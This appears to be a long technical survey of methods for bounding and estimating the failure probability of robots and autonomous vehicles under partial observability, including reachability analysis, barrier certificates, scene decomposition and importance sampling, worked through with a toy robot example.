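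| First scenario | Second scenario | Worst-case failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| bright | bright | 3.0% |
| bright | dark | 32.3% |
| dark | bright | 36.8% |
| dark | dark | 55.1% |
| mixed images | mixed images | 30.7% |

The last row comes from a model built on all the images together, which treats the light as if it changed at random at every step. This model overstates the risk in daylight tenfold and understates the risk in the dark by almost half. The risk also depends on the starting position. If the aircraft starts on the far right with at least 90% probability, the worst case for two bright scenarios rises from 3.0% to 21.5%.

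When the order and number of scenarios are unknown, the failure probability can still be bounded by finding a suitable condition on the starting distribution. From any distribution that meets this condition, every scenario must have a failure probability of at most ε, and the distribution of the runs that survive must meet the condition again. If the starting distribution meets the condition, the failure probability over any sequence of k scenarios is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

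For the robot, the condition can be that its probability of being in near is at most 13.3%. The risk of hitting something in the next two moves is then at most 5.2%. Among the robots that haven't hit anything, the share in near is again below 13.3%, so the same bound applies to the next two moves. Five such scenarios cover ten moves and give an upper bound of 23.4%, somewhat above the exact risk of 20.4%.

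The bound can be too high to be useful. For any mix of bright and dark taxiing, ε was 30.6%, which makes the bound 84% after five scenarios. In a second experiment, a simulated race car used laser measurements to steer around tracks made of straight segments and turns. The bound was 74% per segment for arbitrary tracks, 13% for tracks without left turns and zero for straight tracks, so a designer could conclude that the car's steering on left turns needs improvement.

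The calculation is fast. Preparing the scenarios took about 80 seconds for TaxiNet and six minutes for the race car, and solving all the linear programs took less than 0.2 seconds. But the error rates are estimated by counting errors, without confidence intervals, and the model assumes that errors at different steps are independent. The researchers say the computed probabilities "should be taken with a grain of salt".

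### Controllers that see only images

A model with 15 states cannot reveal a failure that occurs in one particular place. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works backward through continuous positions and headings to compute a backward reachable tube, the set of all starting states from which the system enters an unsafe state within the time horizon. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) computes these tubes for controllers that depend on camera images.

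The method starts from a function l(x) that measures the distance from state x to the unsafe region and is negative inside it. The value V(x, t) is the lowest l that the system will reach between time t and the horizon if it is in x at time t. Working backward in small time steps, this is the smaller of two numbers:

V(x, t) ≈ min( l(x), V(x′, t + Δt) )

Here x′ is the state the system reaches after time Δt under the controller. The tube consists of all states where V is zero or negative. In continuous time, the formula becomes a partial differential equation, and standard software solves it on a grid of states.

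Usually this requires a formula for the controller's action in each state. No such formula exists for a controller that relies on a camera, because nobody can write down how the image depends on the aircraft's position. But the software needs the action only at the grid points, so Chakraborty and Bansal used a flight simulator to render the image at each grid point and ran the network on it to get the action.

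The aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and fails if it gets 10 metres or more from the centreline. The grid has about a million points, 101 for each of three variables (distance from the centreline, position along the runway and heading). The computation took about 6.5 hours, most of it spent rendering images and running the network. Simulating a complete run from every grid point would have taken an estimated 67.5 days, because each run needs a new image at every step.

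The tube was larger on the right of the centreline than on the left. The camera is on the right wing, so it sees less of the runway from the right side. The tube also had a bulge near one position along the runway, where the network mistook a side marking for the centreline and steered the aircraft off. Covering the marking in the images kept the aircraft on the runway. The failure also disappeared at night, when the marking was too dark to see. Random simulation needed 145 runs on average to find this failure once.

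The scenario method's TaxiNet model has no variable for position along the taxiway, so a misleading marking would raise the model's average error rate only slightly. The real errors, however, would all come one after another as the aircraft passed the marking.

The tube contains no probabilities, because the motion and the image depend only on the state. Each starting state either leads to failure or doesn't, so its value in the exact recursion would be 1 or 0. To get a failure probability, the verifier adds up the probabilities of the starting states in the tube. The 2025 scenario method handles a similar taxiing task with measured error rates instead of one image per state, so it produces a probability directly but needs much coarser states.

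The tube is also an approximation and is not guaranteed to err on the safe side. Neighbouring grid points are 1.5 metres apart along the runway and about 0.2 metres across it. If the network makes a dangerous mistake only between grid points, the tube can miss it.

Each further dimension multiplies the number of grid points. In a second experiment, with an indoor robot described by five variables, the grid had about 24 million points and the calculation took 6.5 days. Simulating a run from each point would have taken an estimated 11,000 days. For larger systems, Chakraborty and Bansal suggest DeepReach, which avoids the grid by training a neural network to represent V. The network's estimate of V can be wrong at any point, so the resulting tube needs separate checks before it can serve as a bound.

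### Why beliefs are harder

A policy that acts on beliefs uses the belief as its memory, and there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Only finitely many of them can be reached from a single starting belief within a finite horizon, so the verifier could in principle compute the exact risk by following every history, but the number of histories soon becomes too large.

The verifier can't safely infer the risk at every belief from a sample of beliefs, because the risk under a given policy can jump between nearby beliefs. For example, with one move left, a robot that assigns a probability of exactly 0.5 to "near" goes and has a 10% chance of hitting something. At 0.501 it waits, and the chance is zero.

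The best achievable risk has no such jumps. *Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lesser and Oishi, 2014) works backward to find the policy with the highest probability of staying safe. The belief it uses also includes whether the system has been safe so far, which is the same information as the failure flag.

Backward calculations can score plans with alpha-vectors whose entries are probabilities of staying safe instead of expected rewards. The highest score at a belief is then the best achievable probability of staying safe from that belief. An exact solution has to account for every plan, and with two actions and two possible readings, the number of vectors grows from 1 to 2, 8, 128 and 32,768 in four steps, then to more than two billion in the fifth. Many of these vectors are never the best at any belief, but finding the ones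 that are also takes a lot of computation.

Lesser and Oishi instead keep one vector for each belief in a sample. Every vector still gives the correct safety probability of a plan the system could follow, so leaving some out can only lower the highest value, which is therefore a lower bound on the best achievable safety. This guarantee fails if the true state is continuous and they divide it into cells, because a cell's representative point may be safer than the rest of the cell.

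Lesser and Oishi's example is a heater with a noisy thermometer that has to keep a room between 17.5 and 22°C for five steps. The computation took 50 seconds with a grid spacing of 0.1 degrees for the temperature and 1 degree for the readings, and 30 hours with the finest spacings, 0.01 and 0.1 degrees. Refining the temperature grid lowered the computed safety probability, which confirms that the coarse result was not a safe lower bound. They consider the method practical for at most two or three continuous variables.

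### Certificates over beliefs

Instead of following the beliefs, the verifier can try to prove that none of them ever crosses a certain line. Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, do this with a barrier certificate, a function B(t, b) of time and belief. Suppose the verifier wants to show that the belief in failure at step τ is never above λ. The function has to meet these conditions:

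- B(0, b₀) is negative at the starting belief.
- B(τ, b) is positive at every belief in which the probability of failure is above λ.
- B does not rise from one step to the next, whatever the action and the reading.

If a function of the belief starts negative, never rises, and is positive at every forbidden belief, then no sequence of readings can lead to a forbidden belief. Ahmadi and colleagues define the unsafe states by the system's condition at step τ, so a verifier who wants to include earlier failures has to add the failure flag to the state.

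If B is restricted to polynomials, a solver can search for a certificate by choosing B's coefficients. Checking that a polynomial is never negative is hard in general, but a sum of squares can't be negative, and a solver can check efficiently whether a polynomial is a sum of squares. Some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares, so the search can fail even when a certificate exists. A failed search therefore doesn't show whether the system is safe. Searching over polynomials of higher degree may succeed, but it takes longer.

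The certificate keeps the belief in failure at or below λ after every history, including very unlikely ones. The failure probability is the average of these beliefs, so it can't exceed λ either, but it can be much lower. For the robot over two moves, the failure probability is 2%, but no certificate can give a λ below 11.1%, the belief in failure after a beep and then silence. The difference grows over longer runs, because an unbroken series of quiet readings brings the belief in failure arbitrarily close to 1. For a hidden failure, a bound on the belief can therefore become useless while the failure probability is still small.

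Ahmadi and colleagues ran small experiments. In one, a computer teaches a learner who can hold any of 16 hypotheses, arranged in a 4-by-4 grid. They looked for the smallest number of examples after which they could certify that the learner's belief in the correct hypothesis was at least 80%. For one target, this took 6 examples with an adaptive teaching method and 11 with a greedy one. For another, it took 9 with the adaptive method, and they found no certificate for the greedy one. The greedy method also did worse in sample teaching sequences.

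This experiment uses a fixed-policy version of the theorem that lacks a necessary condition. This version divides the beliefs into regions in which the policy takes the same action and gives each region its own polynomial. Each polynomial must not rise during a step that starts in its region. But when the belief enters another region, a different polynomial applies, and none of the conditions prevents its value from being higher. The robot would face this problem whenever its belief in near crossed 0.5. The verifier has to require, for each crossing, that the new polynomial's value after the step is no higher than the old one's before it.

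Ahmadi and colleagues also use a similar function to enclose all the beliefs a system can reach. Their theorem requires the function to fall at every step, for every belief in the enclosed region. No continuous function can do that, because it would have to fall below its own minimum. A function that never rises is enough to enclose the reachable beliefs.

### One policy or all policies

These methods differ in which policies their results cover. The recursion for finite memory gives the risk of one particular policy. Lesser and Oishi's method bounds the best policy's chance of staying safe. If it shows that a 98% chance is possible, that figure applies to the policy the method computes, not to a system that already uses a different one. The version of the barrier certificate that allows any action at any step covers all policies, including the one in use.

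A simpler bound for all policies comes from the recursion itself. At each step back, the verifier uses the most dangerous action in each state:

vₜ(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · vₜ₊₁(s′)

One backward calculation gives the risk from an opponent who always knows the true state and wants the system to fail. This is an upper bound on the risk from any policy that has to rely on beliefs about the state. It takes little longer to compute than the risk of a fixed sequence of actions.

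For the robot, the most dangerous action is always to go. The bound over three steps is therefore 4.4%, compared with 3.9% for the belief-based rule and zero for a robot that always waits. The bound stays valid if engineers retrain or replace the policy, as long as the actions and their effects stay the same.

For a car, the bound is usually useless because it has to cover the most dangerous policy, which would steer into pedestrians. The bound helps only if the system can't do much harm under any policy, for example because its motor limits it to a slow walking pace. To show that a machine capable of serious harm is safe, the verifier normally has to use what they know about its policy.

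### Unlimited horizons

For a policy with finite memory, the verifier can drop the horizon and solve a set of linear equations. If the robot always goes, let c and n be the probabilities that it ever hits something from clear and from near:

c = 0.9c + 0.1n

n = 0.5c + 0.3n + 0.2

The only solution is c = n = 1, so the robot will certainly hit something eventually. Most machines that keep running with some small risk of failure are also certain to fail eventually, so engineers usually learn more from the failure probability over a shift or a year.

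Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that planning in POMDPs over an unlimited horizon is undecidable. This means that no algorithm, however much computing time it has, can correctly determine for every POMDP and every threshold whether the failure probability stays at or below the threshold under all policies.

The theorem does not rule out an answer for a particular system, such as the robot. It also does not apply to a fixed horizon, where the numbers of histories and plans are finite. Given enough time, a program can settle a check at a single step τ by listing every history, although Ahmadi and colleagues cite the undecidability result for these checks too. Their certificates avoid the problem over unlimited horizons only because the search for a certificate may end without an answer.

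### What each method needs and gives

| Method | What must be known | Result | Size of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled backward tree | Transition and observation models, policy | Lower bound | 1,296 states, 20 steps |
| Recursion, fixed actions | Transition model | Exact under the model | Thousands of states |
| Recursion, finite memory | Both models, memory rule | Exact under the model | Thousands of pairs of true state and memory state |
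| Recursion, most dangerous action | Transition model | Upper bound for all policies | Thousands of states |
| Scenario summaries | Motion, controller, perception errors in each condition | Exact worst case for a known sequence, upper bound for unknown ones | 15 states for taxiing, more for the race car |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Equations of motion, controller, image simulator | Estimate of the unsafe starting states | 3 to 5 continuous variables |
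| Sampled beliefs (Lesser and Oishi) | Both models | Upper bound on the lowest achievable failure probability, only an estimate if the states are continuous | At most 2 or 3 continuous variables |
| Barrier certificates (Ahmadi and colleagues) | Both models, and the policy unless the bound covers all policies | Upper bound on the belief in failure after any history | 16 states |

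## Combining the estimates into one failure probability

A backward search from one candidate final belief covers only the failures that leave the system with that belief. Yildiz and colleagues therefore propose a separate search from each candidate, but they give no rule for combining the results into a single failure probability. Adding or averaging the path probabilities gives the wrong answer.

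### The summation rule

The verifier has to multiply the path probability of each history by the belief in failure at its end, then add up the products over all histories of H steps:

P(f_H = 1 | b₀, π) = Σₕ P(h | b₀, π) · b_h(failure)

To prove this, we start from the fact that every run of H steps produces exactly one history. The failure probability is therefore the sum, over all histories h, of the probability that a run produces h and ends with the flag at 1. Each of these joint probabilities equals P(h) · P(f_H = 1 | h). The second factor is the probability of failure given everything the system has done and observed. It equals b_h(failure) as long as b_h is the correct posterior, which is the belief that Bayes' rule gives with the true models.

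This is why the four contributions in the robot's table add up to its failure probability of 0.02.

The verifier can compute the two factors together by skipping the division in Bayes' rule. The entries after beep-quiet are then 0.1089 for clear, 0.0066 for near and 0.0144 for struck. They sum to the path probability, 0.1299, and the entry for struck is the path's contribution to the risk.

All the histories must start from the same belief b₀. A backward tree usually leads to many early beliefs, so the verifier can replay each branch's readings forward from b₀, letting the policy choose the actions. If the system's runs start from several beliefs, the verifier applies the rule to each one and weights the results by how often runs start there.

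### When the software's belief is wrong

If the robot's software has no state for having struck an object, its belief in failure is zero after every history. A verifier who used that belief in the sum would get a failure probability of zero, however many objects the robot hit.

Smaller errors are harder to notice. Suppose the sensor beeps with probability 0.1 in the struck state, but the software assumes 0.9. After two beeps, the software's belief in failure is 27%, while the correct value is 4%. After a beep and then silence, its belief is 1.4% instead of 11.1%. Multiplying the real path probabilities by the software's beliefs and adding the results gives a total of 1.7%, which is too low.

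If the verifier also took the path probabilities from the software's table, the total would be exactly 2%, even though the beliefs were wrong. When the beliefs and path probabilities come from the same model, the sum always equals that model's failure probability, which over two steps does not depend on the sensor. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the individual beliefs are right.

The verifier has to track the true state and the software's belief together. For each history, they store the software's belief b̂, which determines the next action, and a list w(s) with the probability that a run produces this history and ends in true state s. After the reading o, the new list is

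w′(s′) = Z(o | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, π(b̂)) · w(s)

T and Z are the measured models, while the software updates b̂ with its own tables. The failure probability is the sum of w(s) over all histories of H steps and all states in which the failure flag is set. This is the previous section's finite-memory calculation, run forward with the software's belief as the memory.

### Errors in the total

Adding path probabilities without weighting each one by the belief in failure produces the largest error. The histories quiet-quiet and beep-quiet have a combined path probability of 81.6%, but only 1.8% of all runs follow one of them and hit something. Yildiz and colleagues didn't need the weights in their experiments because every weight was 1.

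A verifier can also overstate the risk by adding the contributions of a history and its continuation. The contribution of beep-quiet after two steps is 0.0144. If the robot moves again and hears nothing, the contribution of beep-quiet-quiet after three steps is 0.0141. Adding the two gives 0.0285 but counts most of these strikes twice. Together, all runs that begin with beep-quiet contribute only 0.0157 to the three-step risk.

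*Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum, 2008) avoids double counting by ending each path when it first reaches a bad state. No path is then the beginning of another, so their probabilities can be added. But the readings don't reveal when a hidden failure first occurs, so the verifier has to use histories of equal length or work with the true states. Counting each strike at the step when it happens gives 2% for the robot's second step and 1.9% for its third, which add up to the 3.9% three-step risk from the previous section.

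Separate searches can also find the same history, particularly if some backward steps are inexact. If two searches return beep-quiet and the verifier counts it twice, the total for beep-quiet and quiet-quiet rises from 1.8% to 3.2%. To remove duplicates, the verifier should compare the full sequences of actions and readings. Comparing only final beliefs would also remove distinct histories that end in the same belief. For example, a robot with a contact switch may hear a beep or silence before the switch fires. The robot ends up certain of a strike in both histories, and both belong in the sum.

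Averaging the results makes the estimate depend on the number of searches. The average of 1.44% and 0.36% is 0.9%, half of what the two histories contribute together. Adding the other two histories lowers the average to 0.5%, even though the verifier has found more of the risk. Each search estimates a different part of the total failure probability, whereas averaging makes sense for repeated estimates of the same quantity.

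For the intersection, Yildiz and colleagues report a mean probability of 5.06% of reaching a collision from the 477 beliefs in their tree that lie two seconds before one. This mean is not the car's collision risk, because it counts every belief equally, whether the car holds it often or never. For one second before the collision, the paper gives a mean of 12.57% and a maximum of 11.95%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because a mean cannot exceed the maximum.

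### Bounds from unexplored histories

When there are too many histories to explore, the verifier can still calculate a range. The contributions of the explored histories add up to a lower bound. For the upper bound, the verifier assumes that every run with an unexplored history fails:

Σ P(h) · b_h(failure) ≤ P(f_H = 1) ≤ Σ P(h) · b_h(failure) + (1 − Σ P(h))

The sums cover only the explored histories. If these are quiet-quiet and beep-quiet, the lower bound is 0.018. The unexplored histories have a total probability of 0.184, so the upper bound is 0.202. This range is enough to reject the robot if the permitted risk is 1%, but not to determine whether it meets a 5% limit.

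*STAMINA* (Neupane, Myers and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to models with a very large or infinite number of states. The program explores forward from the initial state and stops where the estimated probability of reaching a state falls below a threshold. It sends the remaining probability to one extra state, which it leaves out of the lower bound and includes in the upper bound. If the two bounds are too far apart, the program divides the threshold by 1,000 and explores further.

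In one test, Neupane and colleagues calculated the probability that a genetic switch flips by mistake within 2,100 seconds. The result was between 0% and 69.75% with a threshold of 10⁻³, and between 1.31% and 1.36% with a threshold of 10⁻⁹.

The best history to explore next depends on which bound the verifier wants to improve. Adding beep-beep to the robot's explored histories raises the lower bound to 1.96%, but the upper bound is still 16.4%. Adding quiet-beep raises the lower bound only to 1.84% but reduces the upper bound to 5.9%. A search that looks for failures will tend to skip common, mostly harmless histories, but the upper bound stays high until the verifier explores them. To show with this method that a risk is below one in a million, the verifier has to explore histories that cover at least 99.9999% of all runs.

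Exploring the most probable paths first can also miss most of the risk. In an example from Andrés and colleagues, two branches lead to failure. The six most probable paths all belong to one branch, which has a total probability of 0.4. The other branch has a total probability of 0.6, spread over many paths with a probability of at most 0.006 each. Many of these paths differ only in how often they go around a loop, so the researchers replace the loop with a single transition with the same overall effect. A verifier can do this for a policy with finite memory, but a policy that acts on beliefs may never return to exactly the same belief, in which case there is no loop to replace.

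A worst-case calculation can lower the upper bound without exploring more histories. Suppose the verifier has explored everything that can follow a first beep, which contributes 0.016, and nothing that follows a first quiet reading, which has probability 0.83. The simple upper bound is 0.016 + 0.83 = 0.846. But after a quiet reading, the probability that the robot is near an object is 0.024, and if it is, no action has more than a 0.2 probability of causing a strike. The unexplored part therefore contributes at most 0.83 × 0.024 × 0.2 = 0.004, which lowers the upper bound to 0.02. Like the earlier bound for all policies, this helps only if the worst possible action can't do much harm.

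With a detailed sensor, the verifier may be unable to list every possible reading even at one step. *Quantitative coverability for probabilistic well-structured transition systems* (2026) handles systems with infinitely many possible next states by limiting the probability left out at each step. If the verifier applies this method to sensor readings and leaves out at most 0.005% at each of 20 steps, the upper bound rises by at most 0.1 percentage points. Without a fixed horizon, the total left out under a constant limit could keep growing, so the limit has to shrink as the exploration gets deeper. Even then, the procedure is only guaranteed to finish if, with probability 1, a run eventually reaches either the target or a state from which it can't reach the target.

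### Several hazards

A verifier often has a separate failure probability for each hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian or causing a crash behind the car. The probability that at least one of two failures A and B occurs is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If two hazards have probabilities of 2% and 3%, their combined risk ranges from 3%, if the less likely hazard occurs only in runs where the other also occurs, to 5%, if the two never occur in the same run. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 = 4.94%. For any number of hazards, the combined risk lies between the largest single risk and the sum of all the risks, capped at 100%.

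Assuming independence makes little difference here, because 4.94% is almost the same as the sum. It matters far more when an accident requires two things to happen together. If a dangerous situation has a 2% probability and the perception system has a 3% probability of missing something, multiplying gives 0.06%. Without independence, the probability of both could be anything from zero to 2%.

On a road, hazards and perception failures often have a common cause. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) point out in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* that a hazardous environment may also be especially difficult for perception. Suppose it rains 10% of the time. A hazard occurs in 1% of dry minutes and 10% of wet ones, and the car overlooks 0.1% of hazards in dry weather and 5% in rain. Multiplying the average hazard rate, 1.9%, by the average miss rate, 0.59%,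 gives a 0.011% chance that the car overlooks a hazard in a given minute. Calculating wet and dry minutes separately gives 0.051%, more than four times as much. The verifier therefore has to treat each kind of weather separately, like the bright and dark images in the taxiing experiment.

Hazards can also affect each other directly. A car that brakes sharply for a pedestrian is more likely to cause a crash behind it, and after one collision it may block a lane. If engineers model both hazards together with a single failure flag, the first failure sets the flag and later ones don't change it, so the engineers have no overlap to subtract.

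Popov and colleagues do this for several ways a car can have an accident. In their model, the car may recognise a hazard at once, recognise it late, overlook it or react to one that doesn't exist. Each can lead to the same accident state, which the model never leaves. They used drone recordings of people driving at 100 to 130 km/h on German highways to estimate how often hazards occur. On average, about 18 seconds passed between hazards, so a car would face more than a million of them in 9,100 hours.

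Very small probabilities add up over so many hazards. The chance of an accident over 9,100 hours was almost 2% when the car overlooked one hazard in 10,000 and handled all the others perfectly. It was above 80% when one correctly recognised hazard in a million led to an accident. False alarms barely changed the result. These figures depend on assumed accident probabilities. The model also keeps the chance of overlooking a hazard constant, so it doesn't include the effect of rain described above.

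### Splitting a road scene into pairs

Each nearby vehicle is a hazard, but the backward search of Yildiz and colleagues considers only one. A verifier can't simply add the results for several vehicles. If the car brakes for a cyclist, it may meet an oncoming van at a different moment, so the risk calculated for the van alone no longer applies. The sum is a valid upper bound only if each risk comes from a model in which the car reacts to all the vehicles.

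In *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) estimate the failure probability for each pair of vehicles separately, then train a neural network to combine the estimates. In their simulation, a car turns left onto a two-lane road while other vehicles approach. Each vehicle has 900 possible states, made up of its position, speed, lane and turn signal. A pair has 810,000 states, which a computer can handle, whereas five vehicles together have about 6 × 10¹⁴.

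At each 0.18-second step, another driver may speed up, slow down, switch their turn signal on or off, or change their mind about turning. Each driver has seven possible disturbances, including normal driving. The researchers chose the probabilities themselves and gave normal driving 97.6%.

For each pair, they worked backward from collisions to calculate v(s), the probability of a collision from state s. This is the exact recursion from the previous section, approximated on a grid. They then used v to steer simulations towards failures, choosing each disturbance x with probability

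p(x | s) · v(s′) / v(s)

where p(x | s) is its ordinary probability and s′ is the state it leads to. A robot that is in clear with three moves left, for example, ordinarily moves to near with probability 0.1. The chance of a strike is 0.044 from its present state and 0.26 from near with two moves left, so the steered probability is 0.1 × 0.26 / 0.044 = 59%.

If v is exact and failure is possible from the starting state, every steered run ends in failure, and each failing run occurs in proportion to its ordinary probability. When we multiply the steered probabilities along a run, the values of v cancel between steps, leaving the run's ordinary probability divided by the total failure probability.

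For five vehicles, Corso and colleagues combine the results of four pairs:

ṽ(s) = w₀(s) · v_base(s) + Σᵢ wᵢ(s) · vᵢ(s)

Here vᵢ is the collision probability for the car and vehicle i, and v_base is an estimate that a neural network learns from simulations of the full scene. A second network outputs the weights w, which always add up to 1 but can change from state to state. The researchers trained both networks on steered simulations, weighting each run to correct for the steering.

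The table shows the share of simulated runs that ended in a collision and the average log-likelihood of the disturbances in the failures. A log-likelihood closer to zero means the drivers behaved more normally.

| Method | Two vehicles: runs with a collision | Two vehicles: log-likelihood | Five vehicles: runs with a collision | Five vehicles: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 0.8% | −0.31 | 0.11% | −0.44 |
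| All disturbances equally likely | 5.0% | −5.29 | 3.3% | −7.37 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.9% | −0.45 | 0.27% | −0.44 |
| Corso and colleagues | 16.7% | −0.66 | 22.2% | −0.95 |

The cross-entropy method repeatedly adjusts the disturbance probabilities to produce more failures. Corso and colleagues' method found about 19 times as many failures as the cross-entropy method with two vehicles and 82 times as many with five. They describe the improvement over their importance-sampling baselines as one to two orders of magnitude. But compared with making all disturbances equally likely, their method found only about three times as many failures with two vehicles and seven times as many with five, although the failures it found involved much more normal driving.

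The 22.2% from the steered simulation measures how efficiently it finds collisions, not the car's risk. Only the 0.11% from plain simulation estimates how often collisions occur under the assumed probabilities. Corso and colleagues leave a precise estimate of the risk to future work.

Taking a weighted average of the pairwise risks loses information needed to estimate the overall failure probability. If each of four vehicles poses a 1% risk, the combined risk could be up to 4%, but the weighted average is still 1%. Only the base network can raise the estimate above the highest pairwise risk, and nothing guarantees that it will learn to do so.

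To keep the search manageable, the researchers also let only one of the other drivers act at each step, which reduces the number of possible disturbances from 2,401 to 28. This excludes failures in which two drivers do something unusual in the same step. If the drivers act independently with the assumed probabilities, such a coincidence would occur at least once in about 6.5% of 20-step runs. It is unknown how many of those runs would end in a collision.

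Because every pair includes the car itself, the smaller problems also leave out hidden failures in which two other vehicles collide with each other, such as the crash behind the stationary Waymo. Including these collisions requires groups of three vehicles, the car and two others. Each group has 729 million states, and with four other vehicles there are six groups.

Later work also divides a system by its components. *ScenicProver* (2025) gives each component a contract with an assumption and a guarantee that must hold whenever the assumption does. A contract for a camera might require it to detect any obstacle within 30 metres if there is no fog. Contracts can refer to the true positions of objects, so a verifier can use them to describe failures the system doesn't detect. However, a contract also counts as satisfied when its assumption is false. If the camera breaks its contract in 1% of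 runs and there is fog in 5%, it could miss a nearby obstacle in up to 6% of runs.

### Carrying model uncertainty into the result

All these calculations use estimated probabilities, so the final range also has to reflect the limited data behind them. Cleaveland and colleagues choose the confidence they want in the final result, then divide the permitted error among the model's states. For 95% confidence with 20 states, each state's interval needs 99.75% confidence. The chance that at least one interval is wrong is then at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%, even if the errors are related. A model checker finds the lowest and highest safety probabilities that the intervals allow.

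Using more states leaves less data for each one and requires a higher confidence for each interval, so the intervals become wider. With fewer states, detection varies more within each one, and the method has to allow for that variation. In a simulated braking test that started 50 metres from an obstacle at 20 metres per second, the calculated range contained the measured safety probability for every state width tested. Without the allowance, it did so only when the states were very narrow. The guarantee assumes that the allowance is large enough. Cleaveland and colleagues say this largely held in their tests, but they have not proved it.

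For the robot, the two-step risk is the chance of moving from clear to near multiplied by the chance of a strike from near. Based on the counts from the 1,000 test runs described earlier, the first probability is between 8.5% and 11.6% and the second is between 11.8% and 30.5%, each with 97.5% confidence. Multiplying the two lower ends together, and the two upper ends together, gives a risk of 1.0% to 3.6%, with at least 95% confidence.

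This range is cautious because it assumes that both estimates could be at their worst ends together. The verifier could instead draw many pairs of values from probability distributions based on the data and calculate the risk for each pair. If the verifier assumes that every value was equally likely before the tests, the middle 95% of the results runs from about 1.3% to 3.0%. This range is narrower, but it depends on that assumption.

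If the verifier has explored only some histories, they must calculate both bounds for all the model values that the intervals allow, then keep the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound. When they have explored only the quiet-quiet and beep-quiet histories, the lower bound also depends on how often the sensor is silent after a strike, which the engineers estimated from 20 readings. Allowing for all three uncertain probabilities reduces the lower bound from 1.8% to about 0.6%.

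The same approach works for several hazards. If one hazard has a risk between 1% and 4% and another has a risk between 2% and 5%, the combined risk is between 2% and 9%. To have 95% confidence in this combined range, the verifier needs 97.5% confidence in each individual range. The hazards don't have to be independent, and the two estimates can come from the same data.

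## Testing the estimate against simulation and operating records

A simulator records the true state, so the verifier can run the system forward many times and count the runs that end with the failure flag at 1. The verifier can then compare the fraction of such runs with the result of the backward calculation. Operating records come from the real machine rather than a model of it, but they usually contain only the failures that a sensor or a person noticed.

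### Counting failures in forward runs

The estimate and the simulation result are comparable only if they use the same starting belief, policy, horizon and definition of failure. If the simulator draws every state and reading from the tables used in the backward search, the comparison tests only the search, as in the gridworld test by Yildiz and colleagues. Using the more detailed simulator from which the engineers estimated those tables also tests the tables. The verifier needs both kinds of run to tell an error in the search from an error in the tables.

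In n independent runs with failure probability p, the number of failures has mean np and variance np(1 − p). The standard error of the estimated probability, as a fraction of p, is therefore

√((1 − p) / (np))

For a relative standard error of 10%, the verifier needs n = 100(1 − p)/p runs, where p is the probability of failure per run. The robot, with a two-step risk of 2%, needs 4,900 runs. A system that fails once in ten million runs needs about a billion, which would take one processor almost 32 years at one second per run. In both cases, the verifier would see about 100 failures.

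About a third of such estimates will still be off by more than 10%. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives the formula for the sample size needed at a chosen level of confidence. To be within 10% of the true value with 95% confidence, the verifier needs 3.84 times as many runs, or about 18,800 for the robot.

The total number of strikes is a weak check on the estimate. In 4,900 runs, the robot hits something 98 times on average, and the count will usually lie between 79 and 117. A backward search that found only the beep-quiet and quiet-quiet histories would predict 88 strikes, which is within that range, so we could not tell from the total that two histories were missing. We could tell by sorting the runs by history, because about ten of the strikes would end in beep-beep or quiet-beep.

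Sorting the runs by how they end also tests the beliefs. About 637 of the 4,900 runs should end in beep-quiet, and about 71 of those (11.1%) should include a strike. If the sensor beeped after 90% of strikes instead of 10%, there would still be 98 strikes in total, but only about eight would be in runs that end in beep-quiet.

The verifier needs fewer runs if it averages the belief in failure at the end of each run instead of counting flags. For the robot, 320 runs then give the same precision as 4,900 runs with flag counting. But any error in the observation model carries over into this average, so the verifier still has to count flags to check the beliefs.

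### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change:

1. Choose new probabilities for some of the random events. Together they form the proposal.
2. Run the system with these probabilities.
3. Give each failing run a weight, which is its ordinary probability divided by its probability under the proposal. Events with unchanged probabilities cancel out.
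4. Add up the weights of the failing runs and divide by the number of all runs.

Suppose engineers raise the robot's chance of moving from clear to near from 0.1 to 0.5, and its chance of a strike from near from 0.2 to 0.5. A quarter of two-step runs now end in a strike, and each of those runs has a weight of (0.1/0.5) × (0.2/0.5) = 0.08. The estimate is 0.25 × 0.08 = 2%, which matches the true probability of 0.1 × 0.2, and 300 runs are enough for a standard error of 10% of the estimate.

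A bad proposal can undo the gain, and *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues, 2023) notes that it can even make the estimate less precise than plain simulation. Suppose the engineers also expect strikes to follow a beep, so their proposal raises the chance of a beep in near from 0.8 to 0.99. A fifth of real strikes follow a silent first reading, but these now make up only 1% of simulated strikes, each with a weight of 1.6. There is a 47% chance that 300 runs include no strikes of this kind, and the estimate is then typically 1.6%. Getting back to a 10% standard error takes about 1,760 runs. If the proposal gave silence in near a probability of zero, no number of runs would correct the error.

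One safeguard is to draw some of the runs from the original distribution, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does when estimating how often language models make errors. If a tenth of the runs come from that distribution, and the weights account for the mixture, no weight can exceed ten.

For long runs with many disturbances, choosing a proposal by hand is impractical. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) train neural networks to choose the proposal. At each step, the networks take the current true state and return the mean and spread of the disturbance to apply. The algorithm keeps a set of runs, draws new ones from the current proposal, and replaces old runs with new ones according to their weights. It then adjusts the networks to make the runs in the set more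 likely, and repeats. As in their earlier sampler, runs that come close to failing keep a small weight.

Tests of the method used four simulated systems. Each method in the comparison had ten trials of 50,000 runs, and the reference values came from ten million plain runs. The table gives each method's average error as a share of the reference value.

| System | Failure probability | Plain simulation | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent proposal |
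|---|---|---|---|---|
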